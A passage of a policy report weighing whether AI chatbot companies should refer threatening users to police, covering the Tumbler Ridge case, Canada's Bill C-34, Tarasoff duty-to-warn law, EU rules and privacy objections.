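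The study's main limit is that it describes documents, and practice may be better or worse. In the Florida case, human reviewers at Anthropic judged the messages before anyone called the police, although Anthropic's policies don't promise this. A company could also publish an excellent procedure and not follow all of it. The evidence is uneven, since the researchers found no law enforcement policy for xAI and did not review the version of its chatbot inside the social network X. The criteria reflect a choice of values. Someone who cares more about missed attacks than about mistaken referrals would probably drop the imminence criterion and might prefer OpenAI's flexible wording to a stricter rule.

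### Bans and appeals

The case for company judgment is stronger for bans than for referrals to the police. A banned user loses a service but can usually find another, and a ban does not involve the police. The user can also appeal, and Anthropic publishes how often appeals succeed, which gives outsiders some evidence of how well the company judges its users.

| Report | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
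|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic published the figures without explaining the increases. The categories may have changed, because its report on early 2025 mentioned only breaches of its usage policy, while it now also counts commercial and regional bans.

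Anthropic decides the appeals against its own bans, so a 3% reversal rate doesn't show whether it was right about the other 97% of people who appealed. The rate would be just as low if its staff hardly looked at the appeals. It also leaves out people who never appealed, and in the latest period there were about 29 bans for every appeal. Many who didn't appeal were probably spammers who knew what they had done, but others may have given up or opened a new account.

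The number of mistaken bans depends heavily on what one assumes about banned users who did not appeal. If everyone whom Anthropic wrongly banned in early 2026 appealed and won, it made about 42,000 mistakes, fewer than 0.4% of its bans. If it was wrong about users who did not appeal as often as about those who did, it made about 1.2 million. If it also rejected some valid appeals, the number could be higher still.

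The rise to 11% is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic may have banned people more carelessly in 2026, or it may have treated appeals more generously, which would be an improvement. An outside reviewer could distinguish between these explanations by re-examining a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed.

In the European Union, companies have less choice about publishing such figures. The Digital Services Act, a law on online services, requires providers to report regularly on their content moderation. According to the introduction to OpenAI's 2025 report, these reports must cover government orders, notices from users, complaints, and the use of software and human moderators. Anthropic publishes reports under the same law for some features of Claude. US legislators who favor company judgment could copy this duty and still leave decisions about bans and referrals to companies.

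Referrals would be harder to evaluate this way. Someone who doesn't know about a referral can't appeal it, so there is no reversal rate to publish. The nearest substitute would be what the police found when they followed up, and a company would need the police to share that information.

### Whether anyone could check

The main objection to this view is that a published rule does little to bind a company if nobody outside can see whether the company follows it. Suppose reviewers at OpenAI dismiss a credible and imminent threat because they have too many cases. The rule on the website would stay the same, and the user would never know. OpenAI's planned safety report would count one referral too few, and no reader could tell.

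*Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (2026), a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, recommends a clear process for independent researchers and oversight bodies to examine how chatbots behave, and deadlines for companies to answer complaints. This access would let outsiders see what a chatbot tells its users, but to check referrals they would also need the reviewers' records, which contain some of the most private conversations a company holds.

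Supporters of company judgment can reply that the law already punishes companies for deceiving their customers. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the Commission's charges that it had misled users about their privacy. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws that many of them enforce, though the letter concerned the company's control of its models, not its referrals.

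This reply works best when a company has made a definite statement. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" cases involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Since April 2026 its wording has been "we notify law enforcement." If an attorney general showed that staff routinely left such cases unreported, the newer statement would be false but not the older one. Anthropic reserves the right to report users "at our sole discretion," a promise it could hardly break. Deception law on its own therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. The Center on Technology Policy's framework would reduce that incentive, because no covered provider could escape by publishing nothing.

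Penalties can also be slow. The Federal Trade Commission generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order and can seek a fine if the company breaks it. Facebook's payment followed an order from 2012. The laws also mainly protect customers, but the people endangered by a missed threat may never have used the chatbot.

The hardest part would be proof. An attorney general has to suspect something before opening an investigation, and the public learned of OpenAI's June 2025 decision from a newspaper eight months later. One wrong decision would prove little, because "imminent and credible" leaves so much to judgment. An investigator would need many similar conversations, including some that reviewers referred and some that they dismissed. Only the company has those, and attorneys general can usually demand them only if the company has kept them. The California bill would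 at least give investigators some records, because it requires moderators to document each decision.

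## The case for a legal duty to report

The California bill would make companies document their decisions but would still let them set their own referral threshold. Supporters of a legal duty to report argue that because people could die as a result of these decisions, legislators or courts should set the threshold and penalize companies that ignore it.

Supporters of a legal duty to report mainly argue that a company doesn't suffer all the harm its mistakes cause. It may lose a customer and get bad press if it reports a harmless user, but if it fails to report a dangerous one, the victims are mostly people who have never dealt with it. The US law firm Edelson asked in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* whether OpenAI's policies had accounted for the risk of not reporting "or only the risk of over-reporting." Edelson was advertising for clients, and OpenAI says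 it weighs both risks, though it also decides how much weight each one gets.

### Calls for a national rule in Canada

Canadian ministers came close to this view within weeks of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. After they met OpenAI on February 24, Justice Minister Sean Fraser said the government would make changes if the company did not do so "very quickly" (Osman, 2026, *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings*). O'Leary sent her letter that week, although OpenAI may have loosened its criteria before Fraser's threat.

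Premier Eby supported a consistent national threshold, according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). Under a single threshold, whether a threat must be reported would not depend on which chatbot the user chose. At present, a plan to burn down an empty warehouse falls under Anthropic's policy, which covers property, but not under OpenAI's safety notice.

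British Columbia also asked the federal government to make AI companies report violent content to the police. Legislators would still have to decide which violent content counts, because the term, taken literally, would include crime fiction.

Taylor Owen, founding director of McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, and Helen Hayes agree with the province's premise but not its remedy. Their February 2026 brief, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, starts with Tumbler Ridge and a second case, in which users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated millions of sexualized images of women and children without their consent. In both cases, an American company made the safety decisions alone, and no Canadian regulator had the power to examine them.

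Owen and Hayes recommend published safety protocols, mandatory risk assessments and independent enforcement. They warn against starting with a duty to report because it raises privacy and constitutional concerns and does not address a company's earlier decisions about how to design its chatbot. A report to the police comes after someone has spent hours discussing violence with a chatbot, and Owen and Hayes would rather regulate how the chatbot behaves during those hours.

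### What Bill C-34 would require

The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. The bill would create a Digital Safety Act, with duties for social media services, AI chatbots and some other online services, and a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them. The duties would apply only to services above a minimum number of users that the government has not yet set, according to the law firm Torys' summary, *Bill C-34* (2026).

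*Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (Government of Canada, 2026) would give chatbot providers three main duties. They would have to reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content, such as incitement to violence or terrorist material. They would also have to reduce the risk of harmful behavior, which includes posing as a human, giving advice while posing as a doctor or lawyer, and encouraging suicide or acts that could cause death. Finally, they would need "emergency measures in crisis situations."

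The first two duties concern what the chatbot tells the user. They would apply fairly directly to the replies that Follman reported, but not to OpenAI's decision to ban the shooter without calling the police. The emergency measures might cover that decision if a later regulation defined them to include notifying police, but the bill itself does not require anyone to report violent content to police.

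The bill would, however, require each provider to publish a digital safety plan describing any protocols it has for passing serious risks to police, along with data on how often it does so, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*. OpenAI would then have to regularly publish the kind of figure it has so far released only once. But a provider with no protocol would apparently have nothing to describe, and it is unclear whether the Commission could object.

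The Commission could summon witnesses, demand documents, and issue compliance orders that would bind providers like orders of the Federal Court. Its administrative penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. For the most serious offenses, criminal fines could reach C$20 million or 5%, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*.

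Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, welcomed the bill but regretted that it lacked the reporting duty the province had asked for. She said Marc Miller, the federal minister responsible, had told her the government wanted guidelines on reporting instead, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Guidelines are quicker to change than a statute, but the government would probably find it harder to penalize a company for ignoring them.

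The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons debated it in October and sent it to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting in mid-November. By December 5 the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill must then pass a final vote in the House and be approved by the Senate. The government has a majority in the House, so Miller will largely decide which amendments pass there.

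A reporting duty could still be added by amendment, but the hearings have focused mainly on the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and its definition of hate speech. When defending the bill to the committee, Miller cited Tumbler Ridge as an example of the real-world consequences of online hate.

Enforcement would come later still. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes a Conservative member of Parliament who told the House that, by the government's estimates, the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more before it could make rules.

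### The Tarasoff rule

Courts in the United States have imposed a duty of this kind on therapists since the 1970s. US law generally doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person, with exceptions for some relationships. The best-known exception arose from a 1969 killing in California. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient of the University of California, told his therapist that he meant to kill a woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians notified the campus police and said he should be confined. Officers detained him briefly, decided he was rational, and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

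In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person if they conclude, or should conclude, that a patient is a serious physical danger to that person. California put the rule into a statute in 1985. Therapists there now satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the intended victim and the police.

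Most other states followed. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit but do not require therapists to disclose threats, and four that have neither rule. Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, proposes adapting the duty to AI companies.

The facts of *Tarasoff* weaken the case for treating a police report as the remedy. Poddar had stated his intention to kill a named victim, and the clinicians called the police, who let him go. Under a duty that a company could meet just by sending a report, the clinicians would have done enough. This is one reason the California rule also requires an effort to reach the victim, which an AI company often could not make because it would not know who was in danger.

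Lior argues that a duty to warn fits AI companies better than therapists in one respect. A warning breaks a therapist's promise of confidentiality, but chatbot companies owe their users much weaker confidentiality, so the duty would conflict less with those obligations. This argument would be somewhat weaker if courts or legislators gave chats stronger protection. A founder of OpenAI has suggested that conversations with AI may deserve the kind of protection that therapy has.

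Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, accepts the comparison between chatbots and therapists but suggests that a therapist's duty to warn might come with it. In *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), the Lab quotes him as wondering whether that duty would be appropriate "to the extent that someone is substituting chat for a therapist." On that reasoning, a company might owe the public more when a user confides in its chatbot every night than when a user asks it for recipes.

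Lior proposes a narrow duty that begins only after the company's software has flagged a user and a human has reviewed the case. A company would therefore not be liable for a threat that nobody there had seen. The duty would initially cover only the most serious and credible threats. A court would ask whether the company knew someone was in danger and did enough about it, which is a traditional negligence question. It would not first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, a service or a form of media, an issue that complicates many other claims against AI companies.

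She acknowledges several difficulties. Even trained therapists predict violence poorly, and chatbot reviewers usually have less training and never meet the user. A chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users, compared with a therapist's dozens of patients, so even a small error rate would affect many people. Many conversations involve no identifiable victim, and courts applying *Tarasoff* have disagreed about how clearly the danger must point to a particular person.

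The duty could also encourage companies to review fewer chats, because a company would not have the knowledge that triggers it if its staff never read the chats. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance because there is evidence that serious harm is already happening. But under her trigger, liability begins at human review, and OpenAI is the only one of the six companies Cheon and colleagues studied that publicly commits to human review. A company that left every ban to software would face less risk of liability than OpenAI, unless a court treated the software's flags as the company's knowledge.

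### The lawsuits over failure to warn

OpenAI is now contesting this question in court. British Columbia's premier blamed the 30 newest of the 37 private suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province later filed its own suit, alleging that company leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

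OpenAI first responded in September by asking the federal court in California to dismiss the families' suits under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a judge decline a case that a court elsewhere is much better placed to hear. The company argued that the families had sued in the wrong country because the shooting involved British Columbia's police, schools, mental health care and gun regulation, and the witnesses and records were there, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.

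This dispute could matter a great deal to the families because *Tarasoff* does not bind courts in British Columbia, and Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. The families have filed briefs opposing the move.

In a separate motion, OpenAI argues that the law never required it to alert the police. According to Bot Mutiny, it told the court that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person." The argument is that a chatbot company's relationship with a user is unlike a therapist's with a patient, and that even a therapist's duty depends on an identifiable victim. Nothing made public about the June 2025 account shows that the user had named one.

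The second part is probably harder for the families to answer. They can point out that several of OpenAI's own employees thought the police should know, and that the company has since said it would refer the same account today. Both facts suggest that a report would have been reasonable, but neither identifies a victim. A court would therefore have to extend *Tarasoff* both to a new kind of company and to a danger without a named target.

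The families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter through what ChatGPT told her. They could win on this claim even if the court finds that OpenAI had no duty to warn the police, and OpenAI's argument about therapists would not apply to it. The press had reported no ruling on either motion by early December.

A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. As far as the public knows, OpenAI identified the suspect's account only after the attack. On those facts, the company would have owed no duty to warn under Lior's test, whereas in Tumbler Ridge its software had flagged the chats and its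 staff had read them.

Lior also discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, which a father filed in March 2026 after his son's suicide. The father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it. If no person reviewed the flags, the case would show how important it is to require human review. The claim also concerns protecting the user himself, and in such cases the useful warning might go to a relative or an emergency contact.

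### Article 18 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union already has a general reporting duty. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act covers "hosting services," which store information provided by users at their request. If a provider learns of information that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, it must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If the provider can't tell which country is concerned, it can report to Europol, the EU's police agency.

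This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's because the danger does not have to be imminent and the provider does not have to know who the victim would be. But the duty depends on what the provider already knows, because Article 8 of the Act bars authorities from imposing a general obligation to monitor users. Fines for violating the Act can reach 6% of a provider's worldwide annual revenue.

Whether Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to chatbots depends on the feature. The EU adopted the Act in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the text does not mention chatbots. Article 18 probably covers material that users publish through an AI service, such as a conversation shared by public link.

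It is unclear whether private chats are covered. The argument for coverage is that the company saves users' messages and lets them return to them later, much as with files in cloud storage. A company can argue that people use a chatbot to get answers, that storage is incidental, and that the user did not provide the chatbot's replies. The last point matters less for Article 18, because the suspicion would usually come from the user's own words.

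If a court accepted the cloud-storage comparison, OpenAI might have to tell the police about a conversation like the shooter's in June 2025 with a user in the EU, even without evidence of "credible and imminent planning." OpenAI's published threshold does not distinguish between countries, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company applies a lower one in Europe.

### Drafting a workable duty

Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks Canada should consider a reporting rule but warns that a good one is hard to write. Making companies send police every possible suspicion is "just not workable," she told The Canadian Press in February. Police lack the capacity to handle so many reports, and many would concern harmless behavior. The federal government considered a reporting requirement in 2021 and dropped it after strong opposition.

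Reports about harmless users can accumulate quickly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company's software flags 10,000 users in three months, ten of whom are planning an attack. If reviewers identify nine of the ten but also misjudge 5% of the harmless users, the police receive about 509 reports, of which 500 are mistaken. If stricter reviewers misjudge only 1% of the harmless users but identify six of the ten attackers, the police receive about 106 reports and four attackers go unreported. A statutory threshold would make the choice between such outcomes for the company, but it would not make reviewers better at distinguishing attackers from harmless users.

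Laidlaw also pointed out that a legal baseline might not differ much from the policy OpenAI already had. Legislators tend to borrow familiar terms such as "credible" and "imminent," and a company could have complied with a rule containing those terms and still not reported the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

Laidlaw would therefore drop the requirement of imminence and have a company with real concerns about a threat to people's safety tell the police even if nothing suggests that an attack is near. The law would have to protect users' privacy and avoid covering every vague suspicion. Lior's narrower duty covers only cases that a human has reviewed. A legislator could combine the two by requiring a report when a trained reviewer concludes that a user poses a serious danger to others, whether or not an attack seems imminent.

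Such a rule would have to specify whose conclusion triggers the duty to report. In June 2025, OpenAI's leaders overruled some of the roughly dozen employees who had looked at the shooter's account, according to press reports cited by Edelson. If the duty depended on the company's final decision, leaders could avoid it by disagreeing with their staff. If any single reviewer could trigger it, one cautious employee could send a user's private conversations to the police, a serious intrusion on people who never meant any harm. A compromise would let the company overrule a reviewer but require it to record its reasons and keep the file for an inspector.

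A legislator would also need to decide whether companies must look for threats or only report the ones they find. Under a duty to look, companies could not avoid reporting threats by choosing not to look for them, but in the United States such a duty could turn their searches into government searches under the Constitution.

### Three designs compared

These proposals amount to three designs, and the main practical difference between them is who gets to check the company, and when.

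| Design | Example | What the company must do | Who checks it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report specific threats | Article 18; British Columbia's request | Tell police about threats that meet the legal threshold | Police see the reports they receive; a regulator or prosecutor has to discover the missing ones | Fines |
| Duty of care enforced by a regulator | Bill C-34 | Reduce risks and publish a safety plan | The Digital Safety Commission, which can demand documents and question witnesses | Compliance orders and fines |
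| Liability after harm | *Tarasoff*; the Tumbler Ridge suits | Take reasonable care to protect people in danger | Victims and their lawyers, then a judge or jury | Damages |

A duty to report specific threats is the easiest rule to state, and a company that knew of a credible murder plan would have to report it. But the police would not know when a company had failed to make a required report. If OpenAI had been under this duty in June 2025 and had wrongly decided that the account fell below the reporting threshold, the police would have known no more than they did. A legislature could fix this by having inspectors sample the cases that reviewers dismissed, which would in effect add a regulator.

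Liability gives outsiders the most powerful tools for examining a single decision. Plaintiffs can demand internal messages and question the employees who made it, and a judge in the Tumbler Ridge litigation has already ordered the release of chats that OpenAI wanted sealed. But this scrutiny starts only after someone has been hurt and has found a lawyer, and it usually concerns threats the company missed. A harmless person whom the company wrongly reported would have a weaker case, because federal law protects good-faith disclosures. A company worried only about lawsuits would therefore tend to report too much.

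A regulator can examine both kinds of mistake before anyone is hurt. It could sample referrals and dismissed cases and check whether the company applied its threshold consistently. Whether Canada's Commission would do this depends on regulations that nobody has written yet, and on whether it has staff who can judge such cases. Bill C-34 would also leave the threshold to the companies unless Parliament or the Commission added one, so the Commission might end up checking a company against the company's own rule.

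Even a regulator with legal powers may face a challenge when it seeks records. British Columbia's independent privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. By October 30, the company was challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). Six weeks earlier, it had told the California court that British Columbia's interest in understanding the tragedy far outweighed California's.

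## The case for leaving private conversations alone

To check a company's referrals, a regulator would have to read private conversations that the company's staff have already read. Some civil liberties groups and legal scholars object to the company reading them in the first place. They see a chat with an AI as closer to a diary or a counseling session than to a public post. They argue that companies should not scan chats for suspects, and that police should need a warrant to read them except in narrow emergencies.

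A chatbot could still suggest a crisis line or refuse to help plan an attack, because the software has to process a message to answer it. The objection is to the company flagging the user, having staff read the conversation and sending a copy to the police.

Few people defend every part of this position. Some mainly oppose laws that would make companies report their users, while others mainly want to limit what police can demand.

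### Chats as private messages

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, set out the legal argument in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*. He wrote it around the start of March 2026, when ministers were considering reviving the Online Harms Act, a bill that died in Parliament the year before, and people were suggesting it should cover chatbots.

The drafters wrote that bill for social media, where a post can reach a huge audience, and deliberately excluded private messaging from its duties, meaning messages to a limited number of people whom the sender chooses. The bill also did not require companies to search for harmful content, with a narrow exception for material that sexually victimizes children. The government added both safeguards after critics attacked its 2021 proposals for proactive monitoring and rapid reports to police. The Department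 of Justice then cited them when it argued that the bill complied with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

Geist thinks a chat resembles a private message far more than a post, because only the user and the provider see it. Putting chatbots under the bill would have meant weakening both safeguards, because a company can hardly find dangerous users without analyzing what every user types. He also sees little difference between telling something to a chatbot and typing it into a search engine, a text message or an email. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he warned that a reporting rule for chatbots would presumably extend to virtually everything people write, since technology companies handle nearly all of it.

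The comparison with private messages is weak because a phone company only carries texts between people, whereas a chatbot's provider also produces the replies, which can make things worse. Geist accounts for this by separating rules about what a chatbot tells people from rules that make companies watch their users. The comparison with counseling is also awkward for this view, because most US states require therapists to warn or protect people whom a patient seriously threatens.

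Taylor Owen, who has advised the Canadian government on online safety, objected on more practical grounds that companies already monitor these conversations. "We just don't know how and by whom," he said in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026). If he is right, legislators who stay out of the matter leave the monitoring to the companies.

Geist accepts that companies need to monitor users and sometimes escalate a case. He would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. His proposed law would require companies to disclose their standards for escalation and publish yearly totals of what they hand to governments and police. Bill C-34, which the government introduced three months later, covers chatbots after all but contains a similar disclosure duty. Geist's position on referrals is therefore close to that of the supporters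 of company judgment. He gives strong reasons against compulsory scanning but does not ask companies to stop voluntary scanning.

### When police come with a warrant

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, compares chat logs to a handwritten diary. People ask chatbots how to get abortion pills or escape an abusive partner, and EFF argues that they would stop asking if the police could easily get the answers. It wants the government to get a warrant before obtaining the logs, which requires probable cause and a specific description of what officers will search.

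Federal agents already seem to get warrants for chatbot conversations. In the fall of 2025, a court in Maine unsealed the first known federal warrant to OpenAI, according to Best Lawyers. The FBI also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to xAI's chatbot Grok, which Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (2026) took as a sign of general federal policy. But Perkins Coie noted that whether the Fourth Amendment protects chats is still an open question, so the practice could change.

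EFF worries most about "reverse" warrants, which begin without a suspect. Police have ordered companies to search all their users' data for anyone who was near a certain place or typed a certain phrase. Applied to chatbots, such a warrant would cover everyone who entered a given prompt. EFF wants companies to fight these orders in court, to notify users before complying with any legal demand, and to publish how many demands they receive.

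Canada's Bill C-22, introduced in March 2026, would lower the standard for police to obtain subscriber information, such as who holds an account, from "reasonable grounds to believe" to "reasonable grounds to suspect." The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a Canadian civil liberties group, criticized that change and argued that some responses to Tumbler Ridge may violate the Charter's protection against unreasonable search. Osman reported that Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member of Parliament, has proposed an online harms bill that would cover AI platforms but leave decisions about access to personal information to a judge.

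A warrant rule has a large gap. A company that scans every conversation for violent talk does roughly what a reverse warrant would require, but without a judge's approval. If it then volunteers the results, the police do not need a warrant to get them.

### How moderation produces police leads

Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor at Texas A&M University, wrote *Content Moderation as Surveillance* (2021) about social media, before ChatGPT existed. She argued that when companies enforce their own rules, they also collect evidence that police want, without the legal limits that would apply if police collected it themselves.

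The process begins when a company runs software to search for content it bans. Because the software is imprecise, it also flags material that only looks unlawful. The company then has records of users who seem to have broken the law. It may pass some of those records to the police, or the police may demand information about everyone the software flagged. Bloch-Wehba points to the system for child abuse images, in which companies scan voluntarily but must report what they find.

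Courts have consistently treated voluntary scanning for known images as a private search, so the Fourth Amendment does not limit it. Police who rely on such scanning avoid the work of getting a warrant and the risk that a judge will exclude the evidence, which gives them a reason to prefer informal cooperation.

She also found that the Stored Communications Act may allow some reports to police outside its emergency exception. A provider can disclose communications to police if it obtained them "inadvertently" and they appear to concern a crime. Companies could arguably use this provision for whatever their moderation tools find. If the Act covers chatbots, a company might then report a chat about a past burglary even if nobody is in danger. But a court might reject the argument, because a company that builds software to look for such chats doesn't seem to obtain them inadvertently.

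Police can also influence what companies look for. The head of London's Metropolitan Police pressed platforms to remove drill music, a kind of rap with violent lyrics, which she linked to knife crime. YouTube wrote special policies on such videos and gave police a dedicated way to flag them. By 2019, the police had indexed more than 2,000 music videos but had asked YouTube to remove only 154. OpenAI promised Canadian ministers a similar arrangement, with direct contacts with police, although it is meant for reports that OpenAI starts.

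Bloch-Wehba recognizes that companies sometimes resist the government. YouTube kept an anti-Islamic film online in the United States after the White House asked it to review the video, and Google has insisted on a warrant for some location data when the law was unclear. She also doesn't think the Constitution should apply whenever a company does something the government likes. Her main concern is that as companies and the police cooperate more closely, fewer people can examine that cooperation. Companies cite trade secrets, courts seal surveillance orders, and defendants have trouble learning how an investigation began.

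Her argument probably applies with more force to chats than to posts, because users don't write chats for an audience. It is weaker as an account of companies' motives, because OpenAI's referral rule covers threats of violence, which a company has reasons to prevent even without pressure from police.

### Why most referrals could be wrong

Scanning everyone for something very rare also produces many mistakes, even with good software and careful reviewers. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. If its software flags 90% of the planners and only 0.1% of everyone else, it produces 90 correct flags and about 100,000 mistaken ones.

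Reviewers then read the flagged chats and pass on 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the mistaken ones. The police receive 81 correct referrals and about 1,000 mistaken ones, so about 7% of the referrals are correct. Staff have also read the private conversations of about 100,000 harmless people, and 19 planners have gone unreported.

The share of correct referrals depends much more on some assumptions than on others. Each row below changes one assumption and holds the others fixed.

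| What changes | Planners referred | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Software catches every planner | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Software wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless users | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Reviewers pass on 5% of mistaken flags | 81 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Reviewers pass on 0.1% of mistaken flags | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Only 10 users are planning an attack | 8 | 1,000 | 1% |
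| 1,000 users are planning an attack | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |

The share changes a great deal when reviewers make fewer mistakes about harmless people, but hardly at all when they catch more planners. In practice, stricter reviewers would probably also dismiss some real planners, and the table does not account for this.

OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users but made just over 200 referrals in three months, so its reviewers are probably much more selective than those in the invented example. The number of referrals isn't enough to work out how often they are right. If 80 of the roughly 200 users referred were planning an attack, about 40% of the referrals would be correct, but if only two were, the figure would be about 1%.

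A share of 7% might still be acceptable, since police routinely follow tips that lead nowhere. In the example, they check about 12 harmless people for every planner they learn about, and whether that is too many depends on what happens to those 12 people.

### What a mistaken referral can do

In April 2026, RAID, an elite French police unit, arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI had alerted the French authorities. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions, according to Particle News. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and after his release from custody the authorities hospitalized him against his will.

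It is hard to say whether this was a mistake, since the man may have been dangerous and may have needed treatment. It is unclear from accounts of the case whether OpenAI had sent the chat to the FBI. The case does show that a few typed questions can bring armed officers to the home of someone who is unwell.

Police visits to people in crisis can go badly. The Washington Post, which tracked fatal police shootings in the United States for ten years, found that about one in five of the people killed had shown signs of mental illness. The figure covers all kinds of police encounters, and most visits to people in crisis do not end in a shooting. The evidence involving chatbots is limited to individual cases. Psychiatric Times (2025) described a 35-year-old man with severe mental illness who believed that his chatbot companion had been "killed." He attacked his mother when she tried to intervene,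 and police shot him. In what appears to be the same case, NewsNation reported that he had charged at the officers with a butcher knife. Nothing suggests that an AI company had called the police, so his death illustrates the danger of the police encounter rather than the danger of company referrals.

*People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, by Al-Sibai, collects other possible harms that critics raised when OpenAI described its referral policy in August 2025. Someone could pose as another person and type threats to send armed police to the victim's home, a trick known as swatting. A public defender pointed out that criminal defense lawyers often write about crimes. Others expected a rule about violence to expand under government pressure. These were predictions, and Al-Sibai reported no actual cases.

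### People who stop confiding

Monitoring can also harm people whom no company ever reports, if it makes them afraid to ask for help. The best evidence comes from therapy. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *"It Is Never Okay to Talk about Suicide"*, asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalization. Nearly half said they would be more honest if that threat were smaller or more under their control. The sample was small and included only people who had concealed their thoughts, so the study can't show how common concealment is.

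Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared homicide rates across US states as they adopted rules like the one in *Tarasoff*, and estimated that a mandatory duty for therapists to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have avoided treatment or kept quiet in it, or therapists may have avoided patients who seemed dangerous. State homicide rates can't show which of these happened, and many other things affect them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more reporting means fewer deaths.

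*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. This suggests that people avoid even lawful reading when they think someone is watching. The study did not examine social media or whether people confide less in others.

Nobody seems to have measured whether chatbot users hold back for the same reason. Many were angry about OpenAI's policy, but they may not be holding back. The findings on suicide may also apply less well to chatbots, because OpenAI does not send self-harm cases to the police. But a frightened user may not know that, and most of OpenAI's competitors leave open the possibility of doing so. If Osman is right that users tend to treat a chat like a diary or a friend, they may be especially shocked to learn that staff can read it.

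Deterrence can also have benefits, because an attacker who is afraid to ask ChatGPT about past shootings loses whatever help it would have given.

### The people nobody warns

The main reply to this view is that attackers often reveal their plans, and people can be harmed when nobody reports them. An FBI study of 63 people who carried out active shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013 found that 56% had disclosed their intent to someone beforehand. Some attackers now disclose their plans to chatbots. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a growing list of confirmed cases in which extremists talked to generative AI while planning attacks, including a foiled plot in Singapore and the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs.

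OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) records a case in which scanning appears to have worked. A man typed detailed plans to murder his ex-girlfriend into ChatGPT. OpenAI's system detected them, the company told the FBI, and he was arrested before anyone was hurt. A rule requiring a warrant would not have helped her, because police need a suspect before they can ask a judge for someone's chats. Without scanning, OpenAI would probably not have known about the plans either.

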